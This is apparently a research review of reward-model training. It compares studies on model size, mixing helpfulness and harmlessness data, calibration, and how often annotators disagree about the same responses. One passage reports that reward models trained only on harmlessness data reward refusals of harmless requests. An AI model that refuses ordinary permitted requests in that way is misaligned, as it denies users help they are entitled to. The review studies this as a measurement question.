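The oldest of the three comparisons comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained seven reward models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their data include the HH-RLHF preference comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues later used to study pooling.

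Some crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. In these cases, the reward model was trained to rate the other response higher.

The researchers mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data in steps of 10%, from all of one to all of the other, and kept the total at 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind scored far below chance on the other, possibly because a model that has learned only to reward detailed help also rewards a detailed robbery plan, while one that has learned only to avoid harm rewards refusals of harmless requests. In the similar experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, training on harmlessness alone lowered accuracy on helpfulness only to about chance.

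Models trained on a mixture did well on both tests, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models. The researchers also kept the data fixed and changed how much each harmlessness example counted in the loss. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

The two jobs produced different prompts, so below-chance scores may not mean that the targets contradict each other. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models learn to classify a request first and then score the responses by the standard that fits it. Larger models may perform better on any mixture of data from the two jobs because they are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones.

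Another of their experiments supports this explanation. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then measured how far a new prompt's activity lay from that pattern. They scored the method by how often a harmful prompt lay further away than an ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. Larger models did better, and the 52-billion-parameter model did best, at about 0.85. When the method had ten examples of harmful prompts to learn from, it scored 0.86 with the smallest model and 0.94 with the largest.

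The prompts therefore contained the information needed to tell the two kinds of request apart, and even a very small model could pick up much of it. The helpfulness and harmlessness results are mostly evidence about capacity conflict. Some prompts may still have been ambiguous. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could come from a careful parent or from someone trying to provoke the chatbot, and the two jobs would reward different responses. The study did not measure how common such prompts were, so we don't know whether they account for any of the 1.5% that remained at 52 billion parameters.

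The same study found a related conflict between human preferences and skills the models already had. Small chatbots got worse at answering questions and completing text after training on human preferences. Chatbots with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on most of these tests when they had to answer without worked examples, and did about as well as before when they had some. Among models that had first learned to write Python code, small ones also got worse and large ones improved. Bai and colleagues note that the results may be biased in favour of the large models, because the crowdworkers had mostly compared responses written by models with 52 billion parameters.

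### Five datasets in one reward model

In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on five public datasets. Two were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The other three contained comparisons of replies in OpenAssistant conversations, answers from WebGPT (a model that searches the web) and summaries. They sampled about 40,000 comparisons from each dataset, repeating examples from the smaller ones.

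The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the mixed model's accuracy on each dataset and that of a model of the same size trained on that dataset alone. A negative number means that mixing lowered accuracy.

| Dataset | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −2.8 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Harmlessness | −4.5 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
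| OpenAssistant | −2.3 | +2.5 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| WebGPT | +0.3 | −0.5 | +4.9 | +4.9 |
| Summaries | −5.1 | −3.4 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Average | −2.9 | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 |

At 1.4 billion parameters, mixing reduced accuracy on every dataset except WebGPT, where the mixed model got about three more of the 901 test examples right. At 7 billion, the mixed model did better on three of the five datasets. At 13 billion, it did better only on WebGPT, and the averages for mixed and separate training were almost equal. The averages in the table are calculated from the five individual scores. The paper's printed averages differ slightly and put separate training 0.6 points ahead at 13 billion.

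These results fit capacity conflict, but the models differ in more than size. The two smaller ones are Pythia models and the two larger ones are Llama 2 models, and the families also differ in design and training text. The average changes from a loss to a gain where the family changes. Doubling the size within Pythia halved the average loss, but nearly doubling it within Llama 2 reduced a small gain to practically none. Harmlessness gives the clearest sign that size helps, because its loss shrinks with each increase in size, including within each family.

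Many of the differences are also too small to interpret. With about 2,350 test examples for helpfulness, chance can easily move a score by a point. The lasting loss of 1.0 to 1.6 points on helpfulness could come from a conflict that increasing model size doesn't resolve, or from chance.

Dataset size could also explain the gains. WebGPT and OpenAssistant had the fewest training comparisons, about 17,000 and 18,000, so they had the most to gain from judgments collected elsewhere. Shaham and colleagues found the same in translation, where languages with little data benefited most from sharing a model.

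Zeng and colleagues say progress stopped at 7 billion parameters because a model that size already has enough capacity for these datasets. *SoliReward* (2025) found a similar pattern in reward models that judge generated videos, with most of the improvement coming between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and little between 8 billion and 14 billion. It suggests instead that the largest model needed more data, or more varied data, than the researchers had. Either explanation could apply to text, and neither involves people with conflicting preferences.

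In both text studies, the prompts show what kind of judgment to apply, since a request for a summary rarely looks like an attempt to provoke a chatbot. Zeng and colleagues also averaged the scores of their five separate models, and at 13 billion parameters this average was right only 53% of the time. They take this as a sign that the datasets conflict. But the conflict cannot consist mainly of opposite answers to the same prompts, because a single mixed model of the same size was right 71% of the time on the same tests.

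### Accurate choices with unreliable probabilities

Mixing also affected how reliable the model's probabilities were. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, people prefer a response 80% of the time when the model gives it an 80% chance of winning. Zeng and colleagues sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A lower average means better calibration.

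| Calibration error | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five datasets, separate models | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| All five datasets, mixed model | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.056 |

Mixing made calibration worse at every size, and the gap was wider at 13 billion parameters than at 1.4 billion. On helpfulness and harmlessness alone, the mixed model's calibration error was 0.0177 at 1.4 billion parameters, 0.0145 at 2.8 billion and 0.0284 at 7 billion. Increasing model size therefore removed most of the loss in accuracy but not the loss in calibration. The change of model family complicates this comparison too, since the error fell within Pythia and rose only with the switch to Llama 2.

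Contradictory targets could produce errors of this kind. In the earlier example with a 70% majority and a 30% minority, the best pooled prediction of 0.69 is perfectly calibrated across all users, but it is 21 points too low for the majority and 49 points too high for the minority. A larger model would make the same errors.

This does not seem to be the main cause in the five-dataset experiment. The prompts differ between datasets, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. Zeng and colleagues also found that a training method called MORE roughly halved the helpful-harmless error at 7 billion parameters, from 0.0284 to 0.0143, with almost no change in accuracy. MORE adjusts how much each dataset counts in a training batch so that the datasets' combined gradient at the output layer is as short as possible. This weakens updates that improve the fit to one dataset but worsen it for the others. MORE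 adds no parameters, and the finished model receives no information about the source of a comparison, so the error it removed cannot have been part of a loss floor.

It is also unclear whether the errors are towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Zeng and colleagues blame overly extreme scores, which make a model overconfident. Bai and colleagues found that their mixed model was slightly underconfident, while a model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated.

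Poor calibration can affect the finished chatbot. Zeng and colleagues had Alpaca, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, write four responses to each prompt, and then trained it on the response the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 compared the resulting chatbots. With reward models of 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 judged the version trained with MORE better in 45% of cases and the version trained with ordinary mixing better in 32%, although the two reward models were equally accurate. With reward models of 1.4 billion parameters, the figures were 44% and 34%, so a larger reward model did not shrink MORE's advantage.

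### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used far more data and covered a wider range of model sizes within one family. They paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and treated the answer with more votes as the better one, which gave 15 million comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on these comparisons, using each one once.

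The researchers then measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources, which they divided into three kinds:

- **Adversarial tests** pair a good response with one that contains a planted error, misses the point or is incomplete. Loss fell steadily with more training at all three sizes.
- **Objective tests** have a correct answer, as in mathematics, programming or exam questions. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.
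- **Subjective tests** ask which response a person or an AI judge prefers. Loss soon stopped falling or even rose at every size. The smallest model differed clearly from the others, but the 7-billion and 72-billion models did about equally well.

This looks like what contradictory targets would produce, with improvement where one answer is right and none where tastes differ. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. People may disagree about whether short or long answers are better, or about which of two responses is more useful. If the reward model favours brevity and the people who labelled the test favour detail, the model scores badly even if it judges everything else well.

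They tested part of this explanation by adjusting for style. For each test set, they fitted a formula that predicts people's choices from the reward model's scores and from differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. The adjustment mattered little for HelpSteer2, a dataset that trained annotators labelled under guidelines, but a good deal for votes from LM Arena's Chatbot Arena and labels from GPT-4. It also mattered more for models that were larger or had more training, since these relied less on style in their own judgments. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind.

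The adjusted results show that increasing model size can help with subjective judgments too. More training data did not help even after the adjustment, and Wang and colleagues leave that question open.

The larger reward model's advantage also depended on the judge's preferred style when the reward models were used to choose the best of 256 responses from another chatbot. The 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter responses than the 7-billion one. It clearly won on Arena Hard, where the AI judge is instructed to value concise answers. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge receives no such instruction and tends to favour long answers, it came out ahead only after an adjustment for length.

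### When the shorter answer wins

The study also tracked how the models' accuracy depended on answer length during training. On StackExchange, longer answers tend to get more votes. The researchers split their forum test data by whether the longer or shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model was right in 82% of cases where the longer answer had won, but only 57% of cases where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the longer winners then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the shorter winners rose slowly, by a similar amount with each doubling of the training data.

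This resembles the utility ranking in Huang and colleagues' simple model, where the features that help with the most examples come first. Preferring longer answers is an easy rule that works in most cases, so a model learns it quickly. To do better on the remaining cases, it has to learn what makes a short answer good.

The slow progress is not evidence that people's preferences contradicted each other. If people had wanted opposite answers to the same question, the model could have improved on comparisons where the shorter answer won only by getting worse on those where the longer answer won. It improved without getting worse on the latter, so the text of the questions and answers must have contained enough information to tell many of the cases apart. Larger models also relied less on length than smaller ones. To learn a minority pattern of this kind, a model may only need more capacity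 and more examples.

The forum data also contain less disagreement than the number of voters might suggest. Thousands of people may have voted on a question, some for each answer, but the training data record only which answer got more votes, so the same pair never appears with opposite labels. The study did not measure how well the models served people who voted for the losing answer.

### Conflicting tastes or a different audience?

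A mismatch between training and test data could also explain the lack of progress on subjective tests. The models learned from votes on technical forums, but the researchers tested them on the choices of chatbot users, paid annotators and GPT-4. If these groups' preferences differ on average, a model can get better at predicting forum votes without getting better at predicting the test labels. This would not be interference, because the models never trained on the preferences they failed to predict.

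The effect of the style adjustment favours this rival explanation. The adjustment uses one set of weights for everyone who labelled a test set, so it can correct for their average taste but not for differences between them. It revealed an advantage for the larger model, which it could not have done if disagreements among the labellers had been the whole problem.

The trend was also missing in test sets where the labels reflected little disagreement. HelpSteer2 used several annotators and checked that they agreed. The labels in another test set came mainly from GPT-4, which followed a single set of guidelines, so conflicting human tastes are unlikely to explain the lack of progress there.

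Disagreement also cannot easily explain why loss sometimes rose. Suppose 65% of voters prefer response A. The lowest possible loss is 0.65, reached when a model gives A a probability of 0.65. If the split stays the same as models grow, loss should level off at that value. A model that becomes 90% sure of A has a loss of 0.87, even though it still picks the majority's choice. Training on forum votes may have made the models too confident about a more divided audience, or moved their judgments away from that audience's taste.

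Conflicting tastes may still contribute. Wang and colleagues continued training their models on three datasets of judgments about chatbot responses, which brought the training data closer to the tests. The table shows the models' resulting accuracy, adjusted for style, on Chatbot Arena votes and on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with known answers.

| Further training data | Arena votes, 7 billion | Arena votes, 72 billion | MMLU-Pro, 7 billion | MMLU-Pro, 72 billion |
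|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons) | 64.9% | 66.7% | 66.5% | 75.0% |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 63.9% | 66.9% | 66.7% | 75.1% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 66.8% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 79.3% |

Using a model ten times as large raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points on the exam questions but only 2 to 3 on the votes. Small gains would be expected if voters often disagree about the same pair, because no model can then predict most of the votes for the less popular response. But the choice of training data mattered about as much as size. Replacing HelpSteer2 with RLHFlow raised accuracy on the votes by about 2 points in both models, so a mismatch between the training data and the votes could also explain some of the remaining errors. The researchers adjusted only for length and formatting, and they say they could not measure the influence of emotional and cultural preferences.

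*WorldPM* is therefore good evidence that size helps reward models judge correctness, but weaker evidence that it doesn't help them judge matters of taste. To separate the effects of conflicting preferences from those of a mismatch between training and test raters, the researchers would have had to train and test on judgments from the same people.

### Newer studies of size

*CAPE* (2025) argues that when two annotators disagree about which response is more helpful, both are often right by their own values, and that larger reward models only measure this disagreement more precisely. The loss-floor calculation supports this claim for a model that cannot tell the annotators apart. However, *CAPE* uses the claim to argue for a different training method and does not base it on an experiment that varied model size.

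Recent experiments on model size mostly avoid conflicting preferences by taking all their labels from one model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories, then used them to train models that write stories. Larger judges generally led to better writing, even when the judge was larger than the writer. But a single 32-billion-parameter judge had labelled all the training pairs, and it also decided which writing was better.

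A judge model's verdicts are easier to predict than human votes. The 32-billion-parameter judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of the votes on new stories. One of the smaller judges, with 4 billion parameters, agreed with the large judge's verdicts on the same stories 83% of the time. As models get larger, their accuracy at predicting one judge's verdicts can therefore keep improving past the point where differences between people would stop it from improving on human votes.

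Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also used one model, with 70 billion parameters, to label data for reward models of three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. In some experiments they added noise by drawing each label at random with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. With or without noise, a single formula accurately described how performance grew with the amount of data at all three sizes. Random labels can look just like the pooled choices of people who disagree, but they judged every result by the 70-billion-parameter model's scores. A response that this model scores highly counts as good for everyone, so the experiment contains no dissatisfied minority.

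Comparing models with people's average views also hides disagreement. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human preferences from this experiment with those of 75 model configurations, which ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The distance between model and human preferences was proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so a thousandfold increase in size halves it. Size explained only about half of the variation between models. Each model's distance is a single number that compares it with people as a whole. As the squared-error calculation showed, a model that matches the average perfectly is still as far from each person as that person is from the average.

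Testing reward models on a single annotator's choice can also hide real improvement. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots that play characters, three annotators judged each pair of responses. Trained reward models scored about the same as untrained ones when tested on one annotator's choice, but scored higher when tested only on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Models trained on conflicting labels also did well on those pairs.

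Part of the reason is that every model scores about 50% on pairs where people split evenly. If those pairs make up a third of the test set, a gain of 9 points on the other pairs raises the overall score by only 6. A test set of only unanimous pairs removes this distortion and is a sensible way to check whether a larger model has learned the preferences people share. But it excludes every pair on which the annotators disagreed, so it cannot show whether a larger model is better for people in the minority.

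Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) kept the disagreement in their training data in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets in which several people or AI judges had compared the same pair of responses. They mainly compared training methods. In one version, each label was the share of votes a response received, and in another it was the majority's choice.

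An ordinary reward model trained with vote shares as labels gave contested responses more similar scores. It can represent disagreement only this way because it outputs one number per response, no matter how many parameters it has.

Training on majority labels produced less accurate probabilities than training on vote shares. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on majority labels from MultiPref, one of the four datasets, had an average squared error of 0.295 when it predicted human votes on a separate benchmark, compared with 0.236 for the model trained on vote shares. Always giving each response a probability of one half would give an error of 0.25. On RewardBench, a benchmark where one response is clearly better, the model trained on majority labels did better, with an accuracy of 75.9% compared with 71.7%.

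Fang and colleagues also trained models that predict an average score and how much people's opinions vary around it, though these models still give everyone the same score. Comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread, because doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every predicted choice the same, so they added rough ratings of each response from other AI models. For models trained on MultiPref, this raised accuracy on RewardBench to between 78% and 82%, although some of the gain may come from knowledge contained in the other AI models' ratings.

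Both benchmarks have one correct label per pair, so they do not measure how well the models predict the choices of people in the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues did report accuracy for each group of simulated users, but they varied the groups' proportions, not the size of the reward model. An experiment with known groups, opposite labels for the same pairs and models of several sizes would test directly whether a minority's losses persist as models grow.

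## How much of users' disagreement concerns the same inputs, and how can one tell?

Contradictory targets matter more in practice the more often people who send the same prompt want different answers. Many human preference datasets cannot show how often this happens, because only one person judged each set of responses.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built the dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to capture disagreement. They asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial subject, and to rate the replies. The participants wrote their own prompts, so the ratings do not show how two people would judge the same reply.

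The participants did answer the same survey, on a scale from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with averages of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about whether a chatbot should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

### How often people split over the same responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. The study counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all their preferences were slight. It also counted strong splits, in which each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

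Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used far more raters. They asked 123 Americans each to judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour, and then removed 19 raters whose work looked careless. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had American and German participants rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness.

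| Data | Shared items | People per item | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,000 pairs of responses | 4 | 39% of pairs diverge, 11% strongly |
| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 pairs of responses | 3 to 5 | 24% of pairs diverge, 15% strongly |
| DICES, American sample | 350 conversations | 104 | 60% of ratings "safe", 33% "unsafe", 6% "unsure" |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,761 responses | 3.1 on average | Ratings differ in 85% of cases |

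These figures measure different things. Ali and colleagues counted any difference in ratings, however small. If three people were all torn between a 4 and a 5 and chose at random, their ratings would differ 75% of the time.

The overall DICES percentages do not show how often raters disagreed about the same conversation. The percentages would be about the same if every conversation divided the raters two to one, or if all raters judged the same third of the conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues report a high number of disagreements, but their scoring rule probably adds to that number, because it counted a rater's verdict as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 detailed questions.

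The figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are the most useful for ordinary chatbot requests, but small panels make them hard to interpret. Suppose 10% of people always prefer the less popular response. A panel of four will then include at least one of them about 34% of the time. The panel would split about as often if everyone preferred the same response but each person picked the other one by mistake 10% of the time. MultiPref's 39% could therefore come from real minority preferences, mistakes or both.

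How much people disagree also depends on which responses they can choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had selected some of these responses to express opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely in all five countries.

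Language models rarely offer such a choice by default. When the researchers sampled four responses to a prompt from the same model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Without a traditional response, people who would disagree about religion have no reason to choose differently, so ordinary preference datasets probably understate differences in values. The survey probably overstates them, because its responses differed more than a chatbot's usually do.

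When the researchers asked a model for four responses that represented diverse values, traditional responses appeared in 60% of sets. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts.

### What divides people most

On ordinary requests, people disagree about style more often than about politics or morals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read a sample of diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

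| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In 20% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, annotators disagreed about which of two refusals was better. HelpSteer2 had no such pairs, so the mix of prompts strongly affects which subjects seem divisive.

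The DICES conversations covered more sensitive subjects. About 22% of the conversations concerned race, 14% politics and 10% gender, but these shares do not show which subject divided people most. The raters' majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of conversations, and in most of these the expert saw a danger that the majority did not.

### Mistakes, ambiguity and lasting differences

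Two people may judge the same responses differently for several reasons:

- **Inconsistency:** a person misreads something, clicks the wrong button or has no clear preference, and might answer differently on another day.
- **Ambiguity:** the prompt leaves out a detail and people fill the gap differently. They would agree if the prompt included it.
- **Lasting difference:** people understand the request in the same way and still want different answers.

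Inconsistent judgments, ambiguous prompts and lasting differences between users all raise the lowest loss a model can reach when it receives only the prompt, but they have different remedies. Collecting more judgments averages out inconsistency, and a clarifying question can settle ambiguity. Only lasting differences require the model to know something about the user.

Asking people the same question twice measures how inconsistent they are. Suppose a person picks response 1 with probability p and their two answers are independent.

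1. The person makes the same choice both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². Let R be the average of this number over all people.
2. Two different people agree with probability A = P² + (1 − P)², where P is the average of p.
3. Subtracting gives R − A = 2 × the variance of p across people.

If everyone has the same p, people agree with strangers as often as with themselves. In the earlier example, where a 70% majority picks response 1 with probability 0.9 and a 30% minority with probability 0.2, two strangers agree 57% of the time, but a person repeats their own choice 78% of the time.

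In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when their original preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. A change to "about the same" did not count as agreement, so people may have reversed their preference less than 32% of the time.

This is close to how often different people usually agree with each other. *TaP* (2025) cites a usual range of 60% to 75%, and its own annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 prompts. If people typically agree with themselves only 68% of the time, inconsistency could account for most ordinary disagreement. But the 68% figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, and the studies used different tasks. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also judged responses to their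 own questions, so their choices can't be compared with anyone else's.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and measured how well they agreed with their own earlier ratings and with each other. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, even though the researchers had reversed the order of the responses. Agreement between people was low, at 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results suggest stable differences between raters, but being within one point is an easy standard to meet, and the ratings measured similarity rather than preference.

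In their survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues averaged each person's choices over several prompts, rather than repeating prompts, to score that person between 0 (traditional) and 1 (secular). Averaging reduces the effect of one careless choice, but each person probably saw only about seven prompts for each scale. Someone who picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a quarter of the time. Comparing people's scores on one half of their prompts with their scores on the other half would show how much of the spread in scores is stable.

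Ambiguity is harder to isolate, because someone who reads a vague prompt one way will probably read it the same way next time. The clearest test would be to add the missing detail and ask again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead judged the causes of disagreement by reading the examples. For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), one response described the program and the other began to act as the server. When three of the researchers labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately about the causes, with scores just under 0.6 on a similar scale.

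Asking for clarification can also lower a chatbot's score in automatic evaluations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge scored responses to vague prompts 8.5 out of 10 on average when they covered several readings, but 6.9 when they asked what the user meant.

A split between people does not always mean that someone would be disappointed. People who choose differently when they have to pick one response may still find several acceptable (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026). According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), some annotators have no preference until the task requires one.

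### Can a model learn what is particular to one person?

If people differ in lasting ways, a model given the rater's identity should predict their ratings better. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with an eight-billion-parameter model and 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety, including the American DICES data. They gave the model the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a number unique to each rater.

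Giving the model a rater's ID number improved its predictions on new texts much more than giving it demographic details. The details helped mainly when a rater's combination of them was unique and so identified the rater. Neither helped with raters the model had not seen in training. The lasting differences it learned were therefore mostly individual, not demographic. Ali and colleagues likewise found low agreement about toxicity, at 0.33 to 0.44, even among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning.

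Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit when they predicted choices between responses in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Their reward model combined shared preferences with an adjustment for each user. They tested it on PRISM and on 200 users from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, the personal adjustments changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy did not improve even for users with more than 250 comparisons.

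The type of judgment, rating or comparison, may explain part of this difference. Someone who rates every text harshly will differ from other raters on most items, and a model given the rater's number can learn this habit. In a comparison, the same person judges both responses harshly, so the habit cancels out. Some of the lasting differences in ratings may therefore come from how people use the scale rather than which answer they want.

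To check that their method could detect personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, in which two groups of users wanted opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so there was enough data to find a strong, simple difference. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the underlying eight-billion-parameter model did not represent in a usable form.

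### An experiment that varies size and identity

Repeated questions and user identifiers don't show whether a larger model would resolve a conflict. Researchers could test this by training two small and two large reward models on judgments that give opposite labels to the same responses, using prompts that contain no cues about the user. One model of each size would also receive a user identifier.

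The comparison uses each group's gap, which is how much less accurate the shared model is for that group than a model of the same size trained on that group alone. Inconsistent answers lower the accuracy of both models, so they have little effect on the gap. The table gives invented gaps, in percentage points, for four possible results.

| What closes the gap | Small, no identifier | Small, identifier | Large, no identifier | Large, identifier |
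|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The identifier alone | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Only both together | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

- If size alone closes the gap, the groups had only a capacity conflict.
- If the identifier closes the gap at both sizes and size alone does nothing, the targets were contradictory. Even the small model had room for both groups' answers once it could tell the users apart.
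- If only the large model with the identifier closes the gap, the groups have a capacity conflict among conditioned targets. The identifier removes the contradiction, but the small model cannot learn what each group wants.
- If neither closes the gap, the cause may lie in the training, such as how much weight each group received, or the model may have failed to use the identifier.

An identifier helps only if the model has enough examples of each person's choices, so the last result is easy to misread. When Eldagla and colleagues adapted their model to new users with five comparisons from each, accuracy fell by 1.2 points because the adjustments fitted noise. Grouping users does not always solve the problem, since *PLURAL* (2026) describes PRISM as too small even to train a separate model for each country.

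A model may also ignore a user's identifier or use it badly. Researchers can check this by giving the model a different user's identifier at test time. If accuracy does not fall, the model has learned nothing user-specific from the identifiers.

A result can matter a great deal to a few people and barely change average accuracy. Suppose 1% of users want the opposite response from other users in 11% of comparisons, the share of strong splits in MultiPref. Getting all of those comparisons right for these users would raise overall accuracy by 0.11 points, less than the 0.19-point spread between runs in the Community Alignment experiment.

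Personalised models can also score well for reasons unrelated to users' preferences. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for an earlier method, LoRe, put brackets and quotation marks around rejected responses but not chosen ones, so a model could pick the right response from the punctuation alone. After they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

Most studies vary either the model's size or the information it receives about the user, but not both. Orlikowski and colleagues varied the information about the rater and kept model size almost constant. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) likewise added raters' demographics and survey answers, which improved predictions of individual ratings by 22%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) varied size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters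 but always gave the model information about the user. The largest model was only 0.7% more accurate than the smallest.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) came closest to the full design. They trained reward models with three and eight billion parameters, each with and without a profile of the user's earlier questions. They report that the results agreed with their tests of existing reward models, where larger models did not reliably do better and adding raw profiles lowered accuracy.

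However, their benchmark cannot reveal contradictory targets. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has one correct choice, so the same pair of responses never has opposite labels. In principle, a model could get every question right without knowing who asked it.

Nobody appears to have run the full experiment on people who disagree about the same responses. Community Alignment could supply much of the data, because it records who made each comparison and includes many prompts that at least ten people judged. Researchers would still need to ask some of those people again, using both the original prompts and clarified ones, to find out which disagreements persist.

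## Does a larger model work out who is asking without being told?

Ordinary messages often contain cues about who wrote them. Someone who mentions grandchildren is probably not a teenager, and a political opinion reveals a good deal about the person who gives it. Optimists about scale hope that larger models pick up more of these cues and so adapt to each user without being told who is asking. Whether that serves users better depends on how much the cues reveal and what models do with them.

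### How much an imperfect cue can help

In the earlier example, a 70% majority picks response 1 with probability 0.9 and a 30% minority picks it with probability 0.2. Suppose each message also contains a cue that points to the right group 80% of the time. The new loss floor follows in three steps:

1. The cue points to the majority in 62% of messages. About 90% of these come from majority members, so the best prediction for response 1 is 0.83, with a loss of 0.452.
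2. The cue points to the minority in the other 38%. Only 63% of these come from minority members, because the larger group produces many of the misleading cues. The best prediction is 0.46, with a loss of 0.690.
3. The average loss is 0.62 × 0.452 + 0.38 × 0.690 = 0.542.

Without the cue, the floor was 0.619 nats. Knowing the group would lower it to 0.378, and the cue lowers it by 0.077, about a third as much. The 0.077 reduction is the mutual information between the cue and the choice. The cue contains 0.164 nats of information about the group, but less than half of that helps predict a choice, because people in the same group do not all choose alike.

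The table shows the same calculation for cues of different quality.

| | No cue | Right 70% of the time | Right 80% | Right 90% | Group known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss floor | 0.619 | 0.586 | 0.542 | 0.476 | 0.378 |
| Majority accuracy | 90% | 90% | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| Minority accuracy | 20% | 20% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| Total accuracy | 69% | 69% | 72% | 80% | 87% |

A cue that is right 70% of the time makes the model less confident about some users, but response 1 remains its best guess for everyone. The cue has to be right about 76% of the time before it changes any guess. At 80%, the minority gains 48 points of accuracy and the majority loses 16, because the model now mistakes a fifth of the majority for minority members. Overall accuracy rises by only 3 points, so an average would hide most of the change.

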